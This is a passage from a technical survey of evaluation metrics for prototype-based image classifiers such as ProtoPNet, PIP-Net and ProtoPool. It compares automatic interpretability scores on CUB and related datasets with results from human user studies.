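Schlinge and colleagues made a much broader comparison in 2025, using a single code base and the same backbone for every network. Their open-source library, QuanProto, contains 22 measures, 13 of them new to this field. The measures cover five of the Co-12 properties. Output-completeness concerns whether the marked region includes every pixel that affects the match, and continuity concerns whether the match holds after mild changes to the whole image. Contrastivity concerns whether prototypes differ from one another, covariate complexity concerns whether they mark recognisable parts of the object, and compactness concerns how many prototypes the classifier uses.

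The three networks represent different designs. In ProtoPNet each class has its own prototypes, in ProtoPool classes share them, and in PIP-Net classes share prototypes that have no explicit vectors. Schlinge and colleagues also tested ProtoPNet after pruning its background prototypes. They used four datasets:

- CUB and Stanford Cars, the usual benchmarks.
- NICO, with ten classes of animal. They divided the photographs by background colour so that the training and test backgrounds would differ.
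- Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), where the network has to predict 49 visible attributes, such as stripes, instead of one class.

They kept 30% of each dataset for testing, divided the rest into four parts and trained each network four times, leaving out a different part each time. All the networks used a ResNet-50 and a 7 by 7 grid. They measured covariate complexity only on CUB, because it is the only dataset with both object masks and part labels. They also measured output-completeness only on CUB, because their drawing method, Prototypical Relevance Propagation, is slow.

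ProtoPNet and ProtoPool were 5 to 10 points less accurate on the two usual benchmarks than in their original papers, and PIP-Net was about 8 points less accurate. Schlinge and colleagues therefore present the study as a test of whether the claimed properties still hold when training is imperfect. The table shows some of the compactness results.

| Network | Accuracy, CUB | Prototypes in use, CUB | Active per image, CUB | Active per image, NICO |
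|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 2,000 | 1,348 | 15.6 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1 | 1,892 | 1,262 | 15.7 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 205 | 168 | 3.4 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 | 858 | 68 | 70.8 |

Even these simple counts rank the methods differently. On CUB, ProtoPool has the fewest prototypes, but PIP-Net has the fewest active in any one image. On NICO, PIP-Net has by far the most active prototypes. Its active count stays between 68 and 71 on all four datasets, whether the task has 10 classes or 200.

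The count of active prototypes also depends on the similarity function. A prototype counts as active if its score is above a tenth of the highest score in the image. In the toy example from the first section, the highest score was 3.93, so the threshold would be 0.39 and even the poorest matches (0.41) would pass. ProtoPNet's similarity falls off so slowly that a prototype with nothing to match can still count as active.

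About 99.3% of the final-layer weights are zero in both ProtoPNet and PIP-Net, which leaves roughly 14 non-zero weights per species in each. By that measure the two networks are equally compact, although their counts of active prototypes differ twentyfold.

### Where the measures diverge

PIP-Net came out best on most measures. Its matches changed least when Schlinge and colleagues simultaneously altered an image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, blurred it, compressed it and added noise. Its prototypes marked almost completely separate places, and the regions drawn for them matched the network's calculations most closely. But more of its marked region lay on the background than ProtoPNet's. Object-part consistency was low for all the networks, and PIP-Net's was only slightly better than the others'. The published charts are rescaled, in some cases to the largest value among the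 models, so they are more useful for ranking the networks than for judging the size of the gaps between them.

Pruning made ProtoPNet's prototype ranks less sensitive to the altered images on CUB and Stanford Cars, but it did not make the rank of the predicted class any steadier. Schlinge and colleagues attribute this to the complicated way the final layer combines prototypes.

A simpler cause could be that the predicted class changes only when another class overtakes it. In the toy example, noise that cut the head score from 3.93 to 2.90 would put it below the wing score (3.04) and change the prototype ranks, but the clay-coloured sparrow would still lead Brewer's sparrow by 5.94 to 1.47. When two classes have close scores, a tiny change can decide the class while leaving most prototypes in place.

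Pruning also gave mixed results on the ratio of negative to positive weights. The ratio fell from 0.25 to 0.19 on CUB, which Schlinge and colleagues treat as an improvement, but this change is smaller than the spread between runs. The ratio rose on the other three datasets.

The amount of background in the marked region differed clearly between the networks, with ProtoPool the worst. The inside-outside relevance difference should detect the same fault, but it was nearly identical for all of them. It can miss the fault because it averages relevance separately over the bird and the background, ignoring how many pixels each has. Suppose one prototype's region has 2,000 pixels on the bird and 500 on the background, another's has 500 and 2,000, and the average relevance is 0.6 on both the bird and the background in each region. The background overlap is 20% for the first and 80% for the second,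 but the relevance difference is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for both. Schlinge and colleagues suspect that keeping only the top 5% of pixels flattens the relevance values in this way. If so, background overlap is the more reliable measure here.

Two more disagreements arise because one metric measures a peak and the other measures a pattern. In ProtoPool, the highest point of the similarity map moved a lot under mild changes while the overall pattern barely changed, which would happen if several cells had almost the same similarity. In PIP-Net, the similarity values hardly changed but the prototype ranks did, because the softmax confines the values between 0 and 1 and leaves the top five nearly equal.

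### One name for several formulas

Some of the apparent disagreement between papers arises because they use the same name for different metrics, and sparsity is an extreme case. In QuanProto, sparsity is the share of zero weights in the final layer, so ProtoPNet scores 99.3% on CUB. *This Looks Better than That* (Willard, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) introduced the ProtoPNeXt framework, in which sparsity depends on the number of prototypes. By that measure, the same ProtoPNet would score 10%.

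The table lists names in QuanProto that have a different meaning elsewhere.

| Name | Meaning elsewhere | Meaning in QuanProto |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Share of prototypes whose most frequent part appears in at least 80% of their species' images (original score) | Average over the annotated parts of how often the marked region contains each one |
| PLC | How far the box around the marked region moves (misalignment benchmark) | How many grid steps the peak of the similarity map moves |
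| PAC | Relative fall in the highest similarity (misalignment benchmark) | Change across all the values in the similarity map |
| PRC | Number of other species' prototypes that overtake the chosen one (misalignment benchmark) | Number of places a prototype moves, up or down, among all prototypes |
| Completeness | Whether the explanation contains the parts that matter (FunnyBirds) | Whether the match survives noise outside the marked region |
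| Contrastivity | Whether the explanation changes with the species it explains (FunnyBirds) | Whether prototypes differ from one another |
| Sparsity | Roughly, the number of classes divided by the number of prototypes (ProtoPNeXt) | Share of zero weights in the final layer |

QuanProto includes the misalignment benchmark's location and activation change, but calls them VLC and PSC. It uses the name PLC for a different metric, so PLC figures can't be meaningfully compared across papers. If a peak moves by one cell on a 7 by 7 grid, QuanProto's PLC is 1. In the misalignment benchmark, an 80 by 80 pixel box that moves the same distance, 32 pixels, has a PLC of 57%.

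Measures that share a name can give very different results for the same model. PIP-Net had near-perfect contrast between prototype locations in QuanProto but a contrastivity of exactly zero in Turbé and colleagues' FunnyBirds results. Both results can hold because prototypes can mark separate places in an image even when the network provides no explanation for the species it rejects.

The formula for consistency matters most, because Schlinge and colleagues conclude from it that none of the networks ties its prototypes to single parts. The original score is based on a prototype's most frequent part, while the formula in QuanProto's paper averages over all parts. If the library follows that formula, with 15 parts and each part's share being the fraction of images in which the prototype marks it, a prototype that marks only the beak, in every image, scores 1/15, or 0.067. The toy prototype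 that marked the beak in 18 of 30 images and a wing in 9 scores almost the same, (0.6 + 0.3)/15, or 0.060. A prototype whose region covered the entire bird would score close to 1. The average would therefore give lower scores to prototypes that keep to one part.

Schlinge and colleagues describe normalising the part counts but don't give the divisor, so another reading is possible. If they divided by the total count, the shares would add up to 1, and averaging over all 15 parts would give every prototype in every network a score of 0.067. PIP-Net scores slightly higher than the other networks, so the average would have to include only the parts that a prototype touched. A prototype on one part would then score 1, and one that moved between four parts would score 0.25, which is reasonable. On this reading, the low scores would be evidence against the prototypes, whereas on the first they mostly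 result from how the metric is calculated.

Schlinge and colleagues note that PIP-Net's consistency is well below its published purity of 0.93, and explain the gap by noting that purity covers only the ten nearest training images. This is probably part of the reason, since Carretero and colleagues report a consistency of 49.8 for PIP-Net under the original protocol, which means about half of its prototypes fail that test despite the high purity. But the gap in QuanProto also reflects the new formula and the coarser grid.

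The opposite problem also occurs, with several names for one property. Zhu and colleagues' distinctiveness, QuanProto's contrastivity and a new measure from Carretero and colleagues, spatial prototype collapse, all test whether a species' prototypes mark different places. Collapse counts the grid cells where the prototypes peak:

collapse = 1 − (number of different cells − 1) / (number of prototypes − 1)

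Five prototypes that peak in three different cells have a collapse of 1 − 2/4, or 50%. OPAL's average collapse on CUB is 1.7%, compared with 77.3% when Carretero and colleagues removed the competition between prototypes. The calculation counts neighbouring cells as completely different, even though on a 7 by 7 grid the 72-pixel boxes around two neighbouring peaks share more than half of their area. Two prototypes could therefore both mark the head and show no collapse, while distinctiveness would penalise them.

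### ProtoQuant on three tests

Few networks have results on several kinds of test. Janusz and colleagues scored ProtoQuant on purity, spatial misalignment and FunnyBirds, but compared it with different networks each time. The table combines their results with those of Sacha, Turbé, Opłatek and their colleagues cited in earlier sections. The misalignment column compares every other network with the ProtoQuant version that has the same type of backbone, convolutional or transformer.

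| Network | Purity, test images | Misalignment compared with ProtoQuant | FunnyBirds mX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant | 0.47 | – | 0.73 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.46 | Worse on location, activation and rank | 0.48 published, 0.69 corrected |
| ProtoPool | 0.36 | Worse on all three | – |
| ProtoTree | 0.14 | Slightly better on activation, worse on the rest | – |
| TesNet | – | Better on activation, worse on the rest | – |
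| PIP-Net | 0.93 | – | 0.40 |
| InfoDisent | – | Better on location, worse on the rest | 0.68 |
| ProtoViT | – | Worse on all three | 0.78 |

ProtoPNet is the only competing method that Janusz and colleagues included in all three tests, and ProtoQuant did better each time. The margin in purity is only 0.01. On FunnyBirds, correcting the coding error reduces ProtoQuant's lead from 0.25 to 0.04, and ProtoPNet scores 0.74, just above ProtoQuant, when similarity maps replace the boxes.

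ProtoQuant's rank against other networks changes with the test. ProtoViT is less local than ProtoQuant but scores higher on FunnyBirds. PIP-Net is far ahead of ProtoQuant on purity but far behind it on FunnyBirds, partly because PIP-Net scores zero for contrastivity. The FunnyBirds comparisons are rough, since each group wrote its own interface function. Janusz and colleagues show PIP-Net as an unstable network in their opening figure but don't include it in their misalignment results, so their claim that it is unstable rests on that example.

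The older networks in the misalignment comparison also used a weaker backbone, ResNet34, while ProtoQuant used ConvNeXt-Tiny. In Sacha and colleagues' tests, ProtoPNet with VGG16 instead of ResNet34 had an activation change of 7.0%, close to ProtoQuant's 6.8% with ConvNeXt-Tiny.

None of the three tests measures how many prototypes a user has to read. On CUB, the full version of ProtoQuant has 3,000 prototypes and an accuracy of 87.8%. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten highest-weighted prototypes for each species, accuracy fell to 67.2%, and further training of the reduced set raised it to 86.1%. A user would much prefer the reduced version, but retraining changes the prototypes, so their purity and misalignment would have to be measured again.

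### Backbone, grid size and drawing method

Changing the backbone can lower stability with little effect on consistency. Huang and colleagues also tested ProtoPool on a ResNet50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs. Its consistency was 34.6, within the range of the five ImageNet backbones, but its stability was 45.8, almost 10 points below the lowest of them. Deformable ProtoPNet's results were similar, with consistency almost unchanged at 39.7 and stability at only 48.5. The cause could be the pretraining or the architecture, since no other backbone in the comparison was a ResNet50.

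The backbones on which Tan and colleagues' post-hoc prototypes do well also depend on the metric. Tan and colleagues report gains over earlier work in consistency on every backbone except DenseNet161, and in stability on every backbone except VGG19. The size of the gains depends on the method used for comparison. On DenseNet121, they report gains of 3.8 points in consistency and 23.7 in stability, but the gains over TesNet's scores in the 2023 benchmark are 2.1 and 16.7.

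Grid size can reverse a purity ranking. The original PIP-Net produces a 28 by 28 grid on ConvNeXt and has a purity of 0.93. When Janusz and colleagues retrained it with a standard 7 by 7 grid, its purity fell to 0.34, below ProtoQuant's 0.47. They consider this the fair comparison. However, they also trained only the last stage of PIP-Net's backbone, while the original trains much more of it, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the grid.

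Schlinge and colleagues used a 7 by 7 grid for all networks, reasoning that Nauta and colleagues don't describe the finer grid as a core part of PIP-Net. A common grid isolates the effect of the training method, but it puts networks designed for small patches at a disadvantage. Publishing results at both the network's own settings and common settings would be better.

The drawing method affects any score that uses the marked region. Prototypical Relevance Propagation marks smaller and more scattered regions than ProtoPNet's enlargement, which is how Schlinge and colleagues explain why their object overlap, about a tenth of the bird, is lower than in earlier work. Smaller regions also contain fewer keypoints. Prototypical Relevance Propagation fitted PIP-Net best, ProtoPNet second and ProtoPool worst, so the output-completeness ranking orders the networks by how well this drawing method suits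 them. Another method could change the order, as happened with consistency in Carmichael and colleagues' tests.

### Tuning a network on the scores

Developers can use an easily calculated score to choose between networks during training, as Willard and colleagues did with ProtoPNeXt. Their main aim was to find out whether recent gains in accuracy came from new designs or from better tuning. They ran an automated search over training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of prototypes per species, with 12 days of computing time for each configuration. They found that with careful tuning and a switch from Euclidean distance to cosine similarity, the original ProtoPNet could match or beat its successors on some backbones.

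They then repeated the search with a different goal. Instead of accuracy alone, the search maximised accuracy multiplied by a prototype score, the average of three measures:

prototype score = (sparsity + consistency + stability) / 3

Sparsity is their own measure. For K species, P prototypes, a grid of H by W cells and prototypes that each cover h by w cells, it is

sparsity = (K + K/(HW)) / (P + P·hw/(HW))

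For ordinary prototypes that cover one cell, this simplifies to K/P. A network with one prototype per species scores 1, and one with ten per species scores 0.1. Willard and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, which holds only if the network has at least as many prototypes as species. ProtoFM, with 77 prototypes for CUB's 200 species, would score 2.6.

The table lists accuracy followed by prototype score on uncropped CUB test images, for the network with the best validation accuracy in each search.

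| Prototypes | Backbone | Searched for accuracy | Searched for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | DenseNet161 | 80.7 / 60.0 | 79.2 / 73.6 |
| Rigid | ResNet50 | 86.4 / 67.6 | 86.2 / 81.4 |
| Rigid | VGG19 | 74.1 / 50.6 | 73.5 / 63.6 |
| Deformable | DenseNet161 | 79.1 / 40.0 | 79.5 / 42.8 |
| Deformable | ResNet50 | 85.5 / 39.6 | 84.8 / 49.6 |
| Deformable | VGG19 | 74.0 / 17.9 | 75.3 / 33.8 |

The prototype score rose by between 2.8 and 15.9 points, while accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 points. Willard and colleagues conclude that prototypes can be improved with almost no loss of accuracy. But this conclusion depends on picking the most accurate network from each search. Picking by the combined goal instead gives a rigid VGG19 network with a prototype score of 87.8 and an accuracy of 69.8%, which is 4.3 points below the most accurate one.

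Most of the gain could come from sparsity, because the measure with the widest range has the most influence on an equally weighted average. The search allowed 1 to 16 prototypes per species, so sparsity could vary from 0.06 to 1. Stability varied much less in the 2023 benchmark, where every network except ProtoTree scored between 53.5 and 72.1 on the five ImageNet backbones.

Willard and colleagues show a network with 253 prototypes and an accuracy of 86.2%, the same accuracy as the rigid ResNet50 network that scored 81.4. If they are the same network, its sparsity is 200/253, or 0.79. A network with three prototypes per species has a sparsity of 0.33. Raising sparsity from 0.33 to 0.79 would add 15 points to the average of the three measures even if consistency and stability did not change, and the gain in the table is 13.8. Separate figures for each measure would show whether sparsity accounts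 for the gain.

Under the same assumption, the network averages 0.83 for consistency and stability, higher than any network in the 2023 benchmark. The uncropped images may help, because birds appear smaller in them and the 72-pixel box covers more of each bird. Willard and colleagues warn that a prototype on a 7 by 7 grid can cover a large part of a small bird.

Optimising a score also changes what a high value means. The ProtoPNeXt search uses scores based on CUB's keypoints to help choose the training settings, so the keypoints are no longer an independent check, as they were for ProtoPNet. Willard and colleagues kept the test images out of the search, and scores were also higher on those images, so the improvement isn't limited to the photographs used for tuning. But the scores have the same weaknesses on the test images. For example, a search can raise the average by putting every prototype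 on the head, because the formula doesn't reward prototypes for marking different parts.

Willard and colleagues acknowledge that their measures leave out some desirable qualities and that they chose equal weights only because they didn't know what values were achievable. As further evidence, they show eight randomly selected prototypes and put all 253 online, which is better than showing a few hand-picked examples. A stronger test would tune on some measures and report others. For example, if the search used consistency and stability, the misalignment attack and purity would still be partly independent, though purity uses the same keypoints.

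The search results also cast doubt on rankings that use one trained network per design. Willard and colleagues found many networks with similar accuracy and very different prototype scores. For rigid prototypes on VGG19, the selected networks scored from 50.6 to 87.8, depending on the search goal and the selection method. A difference of a few points between two published networks could as easily come from the training settings as from the design. Deformable prototypes scored well below rigid ones on all three backbones, whereas in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, Deformable ProtoPNet has higher consistency than ProtoPNet on every backbone. The studies differ in similarity function, image cropping and what the score includes, and any of these could explain the reversal.

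## Whether the scores predict what people can do with prototypes

The automatic scores are a substitute for testing whether people can recognise what a prototype shows and use it to judge a prediction. Several groups have tested prototypes on people, and a few networks have both automatic scores and results from these tests.

### Clarity, similarity and usefulness

User studies of prototypes have asked about three different qualities:

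- Clarity: whether a prototype shows one recognisable thing.
- Similarity: whether the prototype's patch and the region it matched look alike.
- Usefulness: whether the explanation helps people tell right predictions from wrong ones, or work out what the network predicted.

A network can have clear prototypes and still match them poorly to new photographs. Suppose the head prototype of the clay-coloured sparrow is a sharp picture of a head, but in a new photograph the network matches it to a wing. Participants would call the prototype clear and the match poor. The network might still name the right species, as long as the wing is closer to this prototype than to those of other species. A user who distrusted the prediction because of the poor match would then be wrong.

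Purity and the consistency score both measure whether a prototype's matches show the same part, so they should be related to clarity and similarity. None of the automatic scores involves a decision by a user.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured the usefulness of ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, and assigned 50 to each of 19 studies. The prototype studies used CUB because few people can identify its 200 bird species. Participants didn't see the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

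In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were in it. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought was right. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in the first task and 25% in the second.

Kim and colleagues simplified both prototype explanations. For ProtoPNet, they left out most technical details and showed the matched pairs of patches, which participants also rated for similarity. ProtoTree makes up to ten decisions per image, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two. The table gives the CUB results in percent, and its last column covers only images that the network classified correctly.

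| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions for every method. Their average accuracy across correct and wrong predictions, weighted equally, was 59.8% for ProtoPNet and 51.6% for ProtoTree. Accepting every prediction would score 50%, so the explanations gave participants little indication of whether a prediction was correct.

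Participants did better with ProtoPNet in the distinction task, scoring 54.5%, about twice the chance level. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 30.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 63%. Participants scored 33.8% with ProtoTree, which is poor for images that the network classified correctly. The tree format is unlikely to be the cause, because participants scored 86.5% on questions about a simple example tree.

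For misclassified images, Kim and colleagues report distinction results only for the heatmap methods. Accuracy fell to 26.4% for Grad-CAM and 32.0% for BagNet. It is still unknown whether prototypes can lead a user to the right species after the network has chosen the wrong one, which is when a user most needs help.

The study also compared participants' similarity ratings with the networks' own scores. For ProtoTree the correlation was practically zero (0.06). For ProtoPNet the rank correlations were −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task, neither significantly different from zero (p = 0.49 and 0.12). These p-values match a correlation over ten data points, where a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 in absolute value to be significant, so the ProtoPNet result is weak evidence either way. The ProtoTree result is more convincing, and it fits the mismatched pairs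 that Elhadri and colleagues picked out.

### Clear prototypes with poor matches

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili trained six part-prototype networks on CUB, Stanford Cars and seven ImageNet classes of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. One of the networks, SPARROW, is a version of ProtoPNet whose training pushes prototypes apart. They also included ACE, which extracts visual concepts from images without classifying them, as a baseline. They outlined the strongest part of each heatmap instead of using ProtoPNet's rectangles.

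To measure clarity, Davoodi and colleagues showed participants two prototypes from different networks and asked which marked region contained only identifying parts of the animal or car. The similarity test had the same format, but each option was a prototype and the region it had matched. In one version of each test, participants had to choose one option. The other version also let them answer "both" or "none", which showed how many prototypes or matches they found acceptable.

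To test usefulness, the researchers showed participants the ten strongest prototypes for an image, with the relative strength of each match and a number for each prototype's species. Participants then guessed which species the network had chosen. The researchers left out ACE, which makes no predictions, and ProtoTree, whose tree doesn't suit this format. The table gives the results in percent, using the versions with "both" and "none" for clarity and similarity.

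| Network | Prototype is clear | Match looks similar | Network's answer guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

Participants found most prototypes clear but rejected most matches, even for TesNet, the best network. ProtoTree has the largest gap between clarity (89.6%) and similarity (35.0%). Hesse and colleagues' check of ProtoPNet's patches on rendered birds is consistent with these results.

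Each network received roughly 570 similarity judgements, so the standard error is about two points if the judgements were independent. TesNet's lead of 2.6 points over ProtoPNet could therefore be chance, but its lead over ProtoPool probably isn't.

ProtoPNet's 96.0% in the guessing task seems to contradict the 54.5% that Kim and colleagues found, but the guessing task showed participants the similarity values and species numbers, which allowed them to answer without looking at the pictures. If seven of the ten prototypes belong to species 14 and three to species 87, almost anyone would guess 14. Davoodi and colleagues criticise the earlier study for hiding the similarity values and separating the prototypes by species, because the network uses all of them together. That objection is fair, but the 96.0% is still good evidence only that people can follow ProtoPNet's arithmetic, and it provides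 little evidence about whether the pictures help.

ProtoPool did badly because its prototypes belong to several species at once, so participants saw three species numbers beside each one. Its 48.8% is also a favourable figure, because the study used only images for which the ten strongest prototypes led to the same prediction as the full set. For ProtoPool, that was true of only 12% of predictions on CUB, and of only 39% even with 100 of its 202 prototypes.

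This result is a problem for scores that reward having few prototypes. By the sparsity measure of Willard and colleagues, ProtoPool's 202 prototypes for 200 species would score 0.99 and ProtoPNet's 2,000 would score 0.10, yet people understood ProtoPNet's decisions about twice as often. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven ImageNet classes with one prototype per class, the fewest possible if each class has its own, but Davoodi and colleagues noticed that these prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. A single prototype has to cover everything that separates its class from the others, so it can be close to a region in the feature space without looking like it.

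### Human and automatic rankings side by side

Five networks have both human results from Davoodi and colleagues and scores in the 2023 benchmark by Huang and colleagues. Four of the five also have results in the misalignment benchmark of Sacha and colleagues, and three of the five have published purity scores. The table ranks the networks on each measure, where 1 is best. The consistency ranking is the same on all five backbones. The stability ranking is for ResNet34, the backbone closest to the ResNet-18 in the human study.

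| Network | Clarity | Similarity | Consistency | Stability | Location change | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| ProtoTree | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| ProtoPNet | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| ProtoPool | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | – | – |

TesNet ranks first both in people's judgments and on the automatic scores, but the rankings otherwise have little in common. The squared differences in rank between clarity and consistency add up to 0 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.

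Without TesNet, the consistency ranking of the other four networks is the exact reverse of people's ranking for clarity. The next table gives the correlations for all the automatic scores, with positive values meaning agreement.

| Automatic score | Networks | With clarity | With similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Stability, ResNet34 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Location change | 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
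| Activation change | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Rank change | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Purity | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Location change matches the similarity ranking perfectly. This is plausible because a box that is easy to move by changing distant pixels may also be in the wrong place, and people would then see a poor match. But with only four networks, a perfect match happens by chance one time in 24, and this is the best of twelve correlations. The study also could not reliably separate TesNet and ProtoPNet, the top two for similarity. The result justifies testing location change on more networks, but it is too weak to justify trusting the score.

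The disagreement over ProtoTree probably arises because the clarity question concerns one patch while the consistency score concerns about 29 test photographs, rather than because the score is faulty. A patch that shows only a bird's head is clear, even if the network matches it to a tail in the next photograph. Consistency should therefore agree better with similarity than with clarity, and it does (0.5 against 0.0), although five networks are too few to establish a difference of that size.

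Other differences between the studies could hide a real relationship or create a false one. The human results pool three datasets, while the automatic scores come only from CUB. ProtoPool's accuracy on Stanford Cars was only 49.5%, so its human results include prototypes from a badly trained network. The studies also used different backbones and training. The human study outlined the strongest part of the heatmap, whereas the consistency score uses a fixed box, and changing only how the region is drawn can change a consistency score considerably.

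Even less evidence is available on whether the scores predict usefulness. The study by Kim and colleagues includes only two part-prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Participants did better with ProtoPNet in both tasks, and it also scores better on consistency, stability and purity. With only two networks, though, a score would match the human ranking by chance half the time, and ProtoTree's participants saw a very different kind of explanation. In the guessing task of Davoodi and colleagues, participants' performance has a correlation of −0.2 with consistency across four networks, mainly because participants did best with ProtoPNet, which has the lowest consistency.

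### Ratings and performance within one study

Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these confounders in *DisParQ* by reporting automatic scores and human results for the same three methods. DisParQ assigns every position in an image to one of 1,024 learned concepts, without using class labels. The other two methods are PIP-Net and CFM, a dictionary of concepts built on a model trained with both images and text.

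They recruited 120 people through Clickworker, another site for paid tasks. Participants saw the patches that best matched a prototype and rated from 1 to 5 how consistently the patches showed the same feature. In a separate task, they saw a prototype's patches beside a new image with four marked regions and chose the region that the prototype had matched, or "none of the above". Guessing would be correct at most 25% of the time.

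Participants chose the right region 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 52% for CFM. The table compares these results with automatic scores on CUB and PartImageNet. All figures are percentages, and the PIP-Net scores come from a version trained without class labels.

| Method | Purity, CUB | Right region, CUB | Consistency, PartImageNet | Right region, PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
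| DisParQ | 54.5 | 65.0 | 16.3 | 69.3 |
| PIP-Net | 37.3 | 63.6 | 10.2 | 53.2 |
| CFM | 16.1 | 50.0 | 12.4 | 48.6 |

On CUB, purity ranks the methods in the same order as people's performance, but the gaps in purity don't match the gaps in performance. DisParQ leads PIP-Net by 17.2 points in purity but by only 1.4 points in the matching task, which is not a significant difference. PIP-Net leads CFM by 21.2 points in purity and 13.6 points in the matching task. On PartImageNet, CFM has a higher consistency score than PIP-Net, but people did slightly better with PIP-Net. This consistency score comes from the CFM paper and differs from the one by Huang and colleagues. Training PIP-Net with class labels changes its scores but not its place in either ranking.

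People's ratings also didn't match their performance. On CUB, participants rated DisParQ's prototypes as significantly more consistent than PIP-Net's, but matched both about equally well. On PartImageNet, they gave all three methods similarly low ratings but were 16 points more accurate with DisParQ than with PIP-Net. A score that predicted the ratings perfectly would have failed to predict performance on either dataset. Anyone validating an automatic score therefore has to decide whether it should predict how people rate prototypes or how well they can use them.

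The statistics make the study look larger than it is because the significance tests use the participants as the sample, while each method contributed only seven prototypes per dataset to the consistency ratings. The tests show that other participants would probably give similar answers about those prototypes, but other prototypes from the same method could give different results.

Michalski and colleagues come closer to an experiment, since they changed the prototypes of one network and asked people about the result. On CUB, splitting the mixed PIP-Net prototypes raised their purity, and participants rated most of the results as more consistent. They also rated 84.2% of the split prototypes as more consistent on Stanford Cars and 80.4% on photographs of pets. Purity and human judgement improved together while the backbone and the rest of the network stayed fixed, which is better evidence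 than a comparison between designs. But participants knew they were judging an improvement they had just helped to make. Researchers could measure how much this affected the ratings by showing some participants prototypes split at random.

*ProDG* (2026) explains trained classifiers with generated prototypes. It combines ratings of similarity and coherence with a task in which people choose the explanation that better fits an image. Participants did better than chance on ImageNet in that task. Each question used only three examples from ImageNet and three from CUB.

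None of these studies reports a correlation between an automatic score and people's answers for individual prototypes. Comparing whole networks can't replace that analysis, because a few networks give only a few data points and the networks differ in many ways.

### A precedent from heatmaps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran this kind of test on heatmaps. They showed 320 non-experts an image with a ResNet-34 classifier's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

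The researchers then compared people's accuracy on each image with three automatic scores for its heatmap. All three use a hand-drawn box around the object. The first score is whether the heatmap's highest point is inside the box. The second is the area shared by the heatmap and the box, divided by the total area they cover. The third is whether this ratio is above 0.5 when the heatmap is replaced by a box drawn around it.

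There were twelve correlations across two heatmap methods and two datasets. The highest was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, so the score accounted for less than 5% of the variation in people's accuracy. Nine of the twelve were between −0.12 and 0.07. Kim and colleagues also found correlations near zero between similar scores for Grad-CAM and participants' confidence.

Two features of the design could make these correlations too low. Each combination of image and explanation had only about two answers, so each image's measured accuracy is very noisy. If the true share of right answers averaged 0.8 across images with a standard deviation of 0.2, having two answers per image would reduce a true correlation of 0.35 to about 0.22. The comparison also covered only images that the network had classified correctly, where people were right if they accepted its label, so it can't show whether accurate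 heatmaps help people catch errors. Still, noise is unlikely to reduce a strong relationship to nine correlations around zero.

The finding applies most directly to the scores that measure how much of a marked region lies on the object, since these are nearly the same as the heatmap scores. It applies less to purity and consistency, which compare a prototype's matches across many images, while the heatmap scores are computed on one image at a time. It doesn't apply to locality tests, which don't use human labels.

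The study also tested explanation by example, which is closer to "this looks like that" than a heatmap is. On ImageNet, people who saw similar training images were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Grad-CAM and 72.4% for the confidence score alone. On dog breeds, the examples lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%. For test images altered to fool the classifier, the examples often came from a breed so similar to the real one that participants accepted the wrong label. CUB presents non-experts with the same difficulty, so a prototype could be pure, stable and local and still mislead someone who can't tell a clay-coloured sparrow from a Brewer's sparrow.

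A heatmap from a separate model that marks the most prominent object, without using the classifier, helped people about as much as Grad-CAM (72.1% on ImageNet). People's performance is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful.

### The cost of asking people

The usual argument for automatic scores is that human studies are expensive, subjective and hard to repeat, and each point is partly true. Developers also need quick feedback while they are still changing a network, which is why Michalski and colleagues used FunnyBirds instead of extensive user studies during the design phase.

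Kim and colleagues reply that human studies cost less than people think. Their distinction study for Grad-CAM cost $70, with 50 participants paid $12 an hour. ProtoPNet's explanations took about twice as long to read, at 13.6 minutes per person, which comes to $136. These sums are much less than the cost of the computing time needed to train the networks.

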